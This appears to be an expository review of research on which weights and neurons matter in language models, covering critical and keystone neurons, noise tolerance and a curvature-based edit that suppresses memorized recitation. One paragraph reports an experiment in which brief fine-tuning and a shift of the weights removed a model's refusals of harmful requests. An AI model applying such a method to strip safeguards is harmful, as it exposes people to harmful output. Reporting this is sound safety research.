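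Quantization changes weights less than deletion does. Datta and colleagues stored most weights with 4 bits and kept 5% or 10% of the groups of weights at 16 bits. When they chose the 16-bit groups at random, Llama 3.2 3B solved 29.2% of the coding problems on average. This rose to 35.2% when they chose the groups with the largest average WAG, ignoring signs, and to 34.8% when they used an older, second-order score. WAG clearly beat random selection, but scores varied by more than a point between runs, so its 0.4-point lead over the older score was too small to show that WAG was better. In Gemma 3 12B, WAG beat random selection by only one point.

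### Critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A neuron here is one entry of a vector inside the model, and setting it to zero disables a whole row or column of weights. In a down matrix of Llama 3 8B, a column has 4,096 weights and a row has 14,336.

Their search has two stages:

1. They add random noise to the vectors that represent the input text, 100 times, and measure how much each neuron's activity changes on average. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, which probably swamps the text.
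2. They set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, adding one at a time, until the perplexity of a 30-token passage has risen tenfold.

The ranking probably favours neurons with very large activations, because an entry of 1,000 can change by hundreds while an entry of 1 usually can't.

The search found between 3 and 45 neurons per model, but the damage counted as "collapse" varied widely. Removing three neurons from Gemma 7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹, so the model gave the correct tokens almost no probability. Removing 45 from Qwen2.5-32B raised perplexity only from 7.4 to 101. When Qin and colleagues instead required a hundredfold rise on their test passage, they found no set among that model's top 1,000 neurons whose removal caused it.

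The absolute numbers are more informative than the published proportions. Qin and colleagues report that the five critical neurons in Llama 3 8B make up 2.21 per hundred million of its neurons, which implies a total of about 226 million. They don't explain how they count neurons, and the model's attention and feed-forward matrices have only about 1.4 million rows in total.

### Damage that doesn't add up

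In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Removing all four together increased average loss by 11.4, about 126 times the 0.09 total from removing each one separately.

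A score that treats each neuron separately would miss this combined effect. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that the damage from several deletions adds up, which is clearly wrong here. But collapse doesn't always require several parts to fail together, since removing one super weight is enough to ruin Mistral 7B.

Qin and colleagues also multiplied the output of the critical neurons by various factors in two models with 70 billion parameters. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

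| Factor | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Halving these outputs does little damage, so the collapse depends on a large change. Reversing their sign changes them twice as much as removing them but does far less damage, so their size seems to matter more than their sign.

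Normalization could explain this. When a layer normalizes the hidden state, a massive activation shrinks the other entries by the same amount whether it is positive or negative, and it still shrinks them unless most of it is removed. If the critical neurons jointly produce such an activation, a model could tolerate losing some of them, or having all their outputs halved or reversed in sign, but not losing all of them.

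One of their results seems to contradict this. They report that removing the neurons in three small models changed the normalization values by exactly zero on average, which is hard to believe when the models' output changed so much. They may have compared the learned normalization weights, which don't change when neurons are removed.

### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and mathematics in several languages, and measured neuron activity while it wrote its answers. Within each matrix, they kept the neurons that ranked near the top for all four prompts. They then removed more and more of these until the model failed, and called the removed neurons keystone neurons.

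In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing 90 keystone neurons reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero and raised perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. When 90 random neurons were removed instead, perplexity stayed at 11.8 and no score fell by more than about two points. Removing neurons with unusually large weights didn't reproduce the collapse either.

These are probably not the same neurons that Qin and colleagues found. Ji and colleagues removed 1,077 neurons from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Qin and colleagues removed 10. Keystone neurons also respond differently to scaling, since even modest increases or decreases in their output sharply lowered the model's scores. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fixing each neuron at its average activity did as much harm as setting it to zero, so keystone neurons do more than supply a constant signal. A roughly constant signal could, however, explain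 the results of Qin and colleagues.

### Whether all abilities fail at once

Qin and colleagues tested three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, and each model scored zero on every benchmark after losing its critical neurons. The researchers conclude that these neurons control core language processing rather than particular tasks.

The models scored zero mostly because they stopped producing usable text. Llama 3.3 70B answered every sample question with a string of slashes, and Qwen2.5-72B mixed Chinese characters with brackets and stray code. The benchmarks had strict format rules, and several filters rejected incoherent answers. For coding, the researchers checked only whether the response contained recognizable code, and for one mathematics test they looked for signs of reasoning, such as calculations or the word "therefore". A string of slashes fails all these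 tests even if the model still has the relevant knowledge.

A model's token probabilities can reveal damage before its top answer changes. Asked for the capital of France, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after losing one critical neuron and 46% after losing two, though "Paris" still ranked first. After it lost the third, the probability fell to 0.0005% and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

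After Ji and colleagues removed 126 keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B, it scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on web text rose only 24%, from 15.7 to 19.5. Perplexity rose by a similar amount, 21%, in Wu and colleagues' damaged Llama 3 8B, which still answered many questions correctly. Random guessing would score far above zero on the multiple-choice benchmark, so Qwen3-8B must have stopped giving usable answers.

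Qwen3 models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so small errors can build up. Even removing random neurons lowered one Qwen3 model's mathematics score from 94.2% to 63.8%, while its general knowledge score stayed at 82%.

### Where each method points

The table compares the five searches for sensitive weights or neurons.

| Search | Ranking | Example of a damaging set | Location |
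|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Squared gradients on belief stories, within each matrix | Up to 209,000 weights in Llama 3 8B | All matrices |
| Yu and colleagues | Matching spikes around a down matrix | 1 weight in Llama 7B | Down matrices, mostly in early layers |
| Datta and colleagues | Weight times gradient, across all matrices | 1,500 weights in Llama 3.2 3B | Mostly the last layers |
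| Qin and colleagues | Change in activity when noise is added to the input | 5 neurons in Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mostly down matrices in the first and last layers |
| Ji and colleagues | Activity on four prompts, within each matrix | 90 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All depths and several kinds of matrix |

Some of these locations result from how the searches were set up. Wu and colleagues selected the same fraction of weights from every matrix, then excluded those that matter for web text. About 81% of their mask for Llama 3 8B is in the feed-forward matrices, but so are about 81% of the weights they searched. The share is therefore not evidence of which parts of the model matter most for belief stories. Their claim about queries and keys is based instead on which rows of those matrices contain the chosen weights. Ji and colleagues also selected weights within each matrix, which already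 makes an even spread across the layers likely.

Datta and colleagues ranked all weights together, so their method could have found a concentration in any part of the model. In Gemma 3 12B, one final layer has up to 6,665 of the roughly 21,500 selected weights, or 31%, although the model has 48 layers. But the average score size peaks in the early to middle layers. Researchers using this score would therefore focus on the end of the model if they looked at the most extreme weights, and on an earlier part if they looked at averages.

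The searches also measure activity on different tokens. Ji and colleagues used only the tokens that the model generated, so they would miss a neuron that matters mainly at the first token of the prompt. Qin and colleagues used the input text, which includes that token. This may be why their critical neurons, like super weights, are mostly in down matrices. When they instead removed the 1,000 top-ranked attention neurons from Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose only to 24.4, less than the average of 28.2 after removing 1,000 random ones.

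Each neuron search gives consistent results when repeated. Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons in DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B with 16 different texts in five languages. Ji and colleagues repeated their search of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five groups of prompts, and on average, any two of the resulting sets shared 97% of their combined neurons. But this consistency doesn't show what the neurons do, and two consistent methods can still find different neurons.

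A model can fail in many places because each layer depends on what earlier layers pass on. Finding one damaging set therefore doesn't show that the model depends on it more than on any other set. Two sets in different places could belong to the same mechanism if one creates a signal and the other uses it. To test this, researchers could run all five searches on the same model, count the overlaps, and measure the first token's activations and attention after each removal.

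Training experiments don't settle what the selected parts do either. When Ji and colleagues trained only the weights of the keystone neurons in Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics, its score on school problems rose from 29% to 50%. Training all the weights raised it to 45%. By contrast, Subramanian and colleagues tried to train only the largest weights and failed. But Ji and colleagues chose the keystone neurons because they were active on every task, so the gain doesn't mean that the model does its mathematics in them.

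### How much random noise a model tolerates

The same models can withstand random changes that are much larger in total. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B withstood noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015. Spread over 7.6 billion weights, that noise moves the model a distance of about 130, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Deleting a single weight of value 1 moves it a distance of only 1.

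Larger models tolerate more random noise. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models and found that the range of noise over which scores stayed flat was nearly twice as wide for the 32-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had no clear flat range. Larger size did not protect against targeted damage. Qin and colleagues needed to remove only three neurons from Qwen2.5-72B, the same number as from the half-billion-parameter model.

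Small changes to all weights can also affect some behaviors much more than others. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then moved its weights in the direction that training had changed them. The model soon stopped refusing harmful requests but largely kept its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It had learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", and this was enough to undo its refusals.

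Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes models more robust to weight changes. Chen and colleagues report that the flat range widens as training goes on. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that the same amount of noise raises perplexity more in models trained on more text. Past a certain point, further training made the noisy model worse in absolute terms. Both results could be right, because Chen and colleagues counted correct answers, and a model's probabilities can get worse without changing which answer it ranks first.

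Training can also make a model more tolerant of changes to its weights. Chen and colleagues added noise to a small GPT-2 model's weights at every training step. The model tolerated more noise afterwards, and it lost less of its earlier ability when they trained it further on conversations.

These experiments added noise of the same size to every weight. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) instead added noise in proportion to each weight, the kind of change that the WAG formula describes. The researchers chose this noise because it damages a model gradually and can be confined to particular layers, but they acknowledge that other kinds of damage could produce different patterns of impairment.

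For small proportional noise, the formula predicts no change in the loss on average, because increases and decreases cancel. The average damage comes from curvature:

average ΔL ≈ σ² · Σ sᵢ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the relative changes and sᵢ is each weight's saliency, ½Hw². The cross terms cancel on average because the changes are independent. One could therefore estimate each layer's total saliency by adding mild noise to one layer at a time and measuring the loss, without calculating the curvature or choosing which weights to remove.

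## Separating memorized text, arithmetic and reasoning by curvature

All five searches looked for the parts of a model whose removal does the most harm. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, published in October 2025, instead describes an edit that removes parts to which the model's average loss is least sensitive. The company's researchers developed the edit to make models recite less of their training data. The edited model lost most of its ability to recite memorized text and about a third of its score in school mathematics, but its logical reasoning scores barely changed.

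The edit doesn't use a list of individual weights. It removes directions, each of which is a fixed pattern of change across many weights.

### Why rarely used directions look flat

If a model has memorized a passage exactly, a slight change to the relevant weights can stop it reciting the passage, so the loss on that passage is sharply curved. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy) uses high curvature around a training example as a sign that a network has memorized it, but measures the curvature by changing the example instead of the weights.

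Averaging over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose an average covers 1,000 texts, including one memorized passage. All the texts depend on direction A, but only the memorized passage depends on direction B.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for the memorized passage | 2 | 500 |
| Curvature for each of the other 999 texts | 2 | 0 |
| Average curvature | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in the passage's loss after a step of 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
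| Rise in the average loss after a step of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The average loss curves only a quarter as much along B as along A. But if the model gave each correct token in the passage a probability of 99%, the step along B would cut that probability to about 8%. If 50 of the texts were memorized and each had its own direction like B, steps along all 50 directions would ruin the model's recall of all 50 texts and raise the average loss by only 0.125.

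Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. The Fisher matrix is an average of one matrix per example, so averaging shrinks the curvature along a direction that matters to only one of N examples by a factor of about N, while the curvature along directions that all examples share keeps its size.

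### How K-FAC approximates curvature

The Hessian for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 281 trillion entries, so the Goodfire edit uses a much smaller approximation called K-FAC. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training.

Let a be the vector that enters a weight matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. For one token, the gradient of the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry that links this weight to the one in row k and column l is the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ over many tokens. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of two averages:

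average(gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ) ≈ average(gᵢgₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ)

This leaves two matrices to store, A for the inputs and G for the output gradients. They are covariance matrices computed without subtracting the means, and together they have about 33.6 million entries in this example. To compute the gradients, the researchers sampled each next token from the model's own predictions instead of using the real next token. This gives an estimate of the true Fisher and avoids the main flaw of the empirical Fisher.

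K-FAC is exact if the inputs and gradients vary independently, but they don't along rarely used directions. Suppose only the memorized passage, one of 1,000 texts, has an input or gradient along direction B. The exact average divides the passage's curvature of 500 by 1,000, giving 0.5. K-FAC averages the inputs and gradients separately, so it divides by 1,000 twice and gives 0.0005. If every text uses direction A equally, both methods give 2. K-FAC therefore exaggerates how flat rarely used directions are, which may make them easier to find when editing the weights.

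The separation doesn't depend entirely on this exaggeration, because Bernstein and colleagues also found it with the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorize. When they kept only the 45 steepest directions in the first layer, the classifier labeled photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, the two kinds of image didn't separate at all.

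### Removing the flat part of a matrix

The eigenvectors v of A are patterns in the input, and the eigenvectors u of G are patterns in the output. Each pair defines one direction for the weight matrix, and the curvature along it is the product of the two eigenvalues. Any weight matrix W is a sum of these directions:

W = Σ cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The researchers ranked the directions by curvature and kept just enough of the steepest ones to account for 60% of the total. They set the coefficient c of every other direction to zero and converted the result back into ordinary weights. A few directions usually account for most of the curvature, so the edit probably removes most of the directions in each matrix it changes.

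An example with two weights shows why listing individual weights can't isolate a flat direction. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the curvature is 100 when both rise together but only 1 when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. Setting both weights to 0.5 removes their component along the flat direction and raises the loss by 0.01. Each weight on its own has a curvature of 50.5, so deleting the first raises the loss by about 9. Both weights look sensitive because they contribute to the steep direction, even though they also contribute to the flat one.

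*EigenDamage* (2019) points out that the weights in this basis also contribute almost independently, so the cross terms that make scores for single weights less reliable matter less. It used the basis to shrink networks with as little harm as possible. The Goodfire edit has a different aim and ignores the size of c, so it can remove a flat direction that contributes a lot to the output.

### Recitation before and after

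In the main tests, the researchers edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo 2 7B, six of the model's 96 feed-forward matrices. They estimated the curvature using only ordinary text, but used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

They tested the model on passages from Dolma, a large collection of training text, that it had continued word for word for at least 48 tokens. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens it had supplied correctly, and kept these quotations out of all tuning.

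For comparison, they applied BalancedSubnet, the most effective of 17 methods tested in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024). BalancedSubnet learns a mask over individual feed-forward weights that raises the loss on passages the model should forget and keeps it low on other text. A third edit used singular value decomposition (SVD), which requires no data, to split a matrix into components ranked by size, and then removed the smallest components.

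| OLMo 2 7B | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma passages recited exactly (%) | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Quotations recited exactly (%) | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 17.5 |
| Quotations at least 75% correct (%) | 100 | 23.8 | 79.0 | 30.4 |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those it had trained on, but much less well on the quotations. The edited model often repeated "measure" when given the start of a memorized passage, and sometimes after ordinary prompts such as "The opposite of up is". On ordinary text, though, BalancedSubnet changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens less than the curvature edit did.

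The SVD edit suppressed exact recitation about as well as the curvature edit, with slightly lower perplexity, which weakens the case for curvature. In the one-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotations intact compared with 39.6% for SVD. The published task scores don't cover the SVD edit, so it could affect the same abilities.

After the edit, the 7B model still continued the opening of the US Constitution correctly, and it gave the first line of *Harry Potter* with "London" added to the address. These texts occur so often in the data that the directions they use may look less flat. The researchers warn that suppressed passages may resurface after further training, and Goodfire describes the method as immature and sometimes heavy-handed.

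They ran a cleaner test on an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. The wrong labels were random, so the model could only have learned them by memorizing them. Before the edit, it gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of the mislabeled images and the right one for 10.5%. After the edit, those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

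### Which abilities survived

The table gives the 7B model's scores in per cent. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, so it serves as a control for general damage.

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
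| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

The researchers summarize the results as a spectrum. The edited model kept 3–16% of its recitation, 66–74% of its mathematics scores, 74–86% of its recall of facts, 93–99% of its scores on questions with a source text, and 95–106% of its logical reasoning. The mathematics range excludes the multi-step arithmetic test, on which the model kept only 40% of its score.

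This damage is selective, and the comparison with BalancedSubnet is more convincing evidence of that than a random control would be. The two edits raised perplexity by similar amounts, but the multi-step arithmetic score fell 2 points after BalancedSubnet and 17.6 after the curvature edit. The counting result is less clear because both edits damaged that ability. The two trivia tests are also well matched, since their starting scores are close and they differ mainly in whether the model can read the answer in a text. The curvature edit lowered the trivia score by 13.2 points without a source text and by 4.0 with one.

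The evidence that logical reasoning survived the edit is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Some tests couldn't detect much damage because the unedited model already scored near chance, such as the 15.2% it got when tracking seven shuffled objects. The gain of 4.8 points in evaluating true/false expressions is only 12 questions out of 250. In the published example of better reasoning, the edited model wrongly evaluates "false or not true" as true, and its final answer is right only because it then combines that result with "and false". However, the edit lowered scores by only about one point on average across the 25 tests in the same collection that don't involve multi-step arithmetic or counting, and several of those scores were well above chance.

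Some types of fact also survived better than others. The model's score on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, but its score on naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits the idea that directions look flat when few texts use them, but the researchers ranked the types of fact by frequency only roughly, using results from an older OLMo model with different training data.

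The researchers checked the explanation by measuring how strongly each task's inputs activated the directions in the edited layers. Memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions that supplied the relevant fact did. The ratio of activation in the flattest half to activation in the steepest tenth was higher for simple sums than for ordinary text. These results are correlations, but they match the order in which the abilities failed.

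### What the arithmetic errors suggest

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model could still plan the calculation. It wrote the same solution as the original model and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Such errors could mean that the model had memorized its sums, or that it calculates with parts it rarely uses for anything else. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes something between the two. In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model account for most of its arithmetic, and that most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. Each rule contributes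 a little, and the correct answer gets the most support. A neuron with such a narrow rule would matter for very few texts, so its average curvature would be low.

Other studies have found more general mechanisms. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models represent numbers as points on helices and add two numbers by combining their helices into the one for their sum. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also works out which month comes six months after August. But even a general method of addition could have low average curvature, because most text doesn't require addition. The curvature researchers acknowledge that flat directions could contain precise, sophisticated structure as well as memorized patterns.

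The kind of error might help distinguish these explanations. *The Shape of Addition* attributes common off-by-one errors to noise that pushes the model's internal carry values across a threshold. It also suggests that a model may still have the correct parts of an answer when it writes the wrong number. In the sheep problem, only the tens digit was wrong, but one error is not enough to decide between the explanations.

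Changing the text used to measure curvature would better test whether OLMo adds with a general mechanism or many narrow rules. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier with some false labels. In one of the later layers, removing flat directions separated true labels from false ones well when they computed the Fisher matrix only on correctly labeled images, and less well when they included the false labels. This shows that whether a direction looks flat depends on the data used to measure it. Researchers could measure OLMo's curvature on a large, varied set of sums and repeat the edit. A general addition mechanism would now look steep, so the edit would spare it. Narrow rules would each apply to only a few of the sums, so many would still look flat and the edit would still damage arithmetic.

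### What this predicts for a search for one capability

Two methods for updating models support the idea that high average curvature marks weights that many abilities share. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, change what a model says about particular facts while moving its weights only in directions that are flat for general text. Their edits lowered general abilities by less than 1% on average. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, use the same principle to teach models new skills or make them forget. Under their approximation, the harm to other abilities from changing a matrix is at most

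½ × highest curvature among the allowed directions × squared size of the change

Ikram and colleagues make limited changes along flat directions, while the Goodfire edit deletes whatever the matrix had there. The harm grows with the square of the change, so a small change along a direction can do little harm even if that direction is necessary. Ikram and colleagues' results on school mathematics are therefore compatible with the loss of arithmetic in OLMo.

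Most searches for sensitive weights, including the one by Wu and colleagues, select weights with high average sensitivity. Wu and colleagues measured sensitivity on belief stories, so the weights of a mechanism that the model uses for every such story wouldn't necessarily have low curvature. But weights that the model needs for all text would also have high curvature on those stories, and probably higher. The table gives invented curvatures for three weights.

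| Weight needed for | Belief stories | Web text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Any question about a story | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Beliefs only | 5 | 0.01 | 500 |

Suppose a search lists every weight with a curvature above 50 on the stories, then removes those above 50 on web text. It keeps only the second weight and misses the one that serves beliefs. Ranking weights by the ratio of their curvature on the stories to their curvature on web text would put the belief weight first. But the smallest curvature estimates are the least reliable, and a weight can have a high ratio merely because it is rarely used for web text.

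The search becomes harder still if a capability consists of many narrow rules. If results were spread evenly up to 1,000, a neuron that helps only when the result is between 150 and 180 would matter for about 3% of sums, so it would look fairly flat even in an average over only sums. The highest scores would go to parts that every sum needs, such as the few attention heads that Nikankin and colleagues found copying the numbers and the operator to the final token. Deleting those parts would ruin the model's arithmetic, although the calculation happens elsewhere.

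A mask chosen for high average sensitivity should therefore tend to damage many abilities, while removing flat directions should mainly damage precise skills that few texts require. The published scores for the edited OLMo model don't include false-belief stories. If the edited model did as well on these stories as on logic tests, the model would probably be using widely shared mechanisms to handle beliefs. A large drop on these stories, but not on photograph stories of similar difficulty, would suggest that it uses more specialized mechanisms, which a search for high average sensitivity could easily miss.
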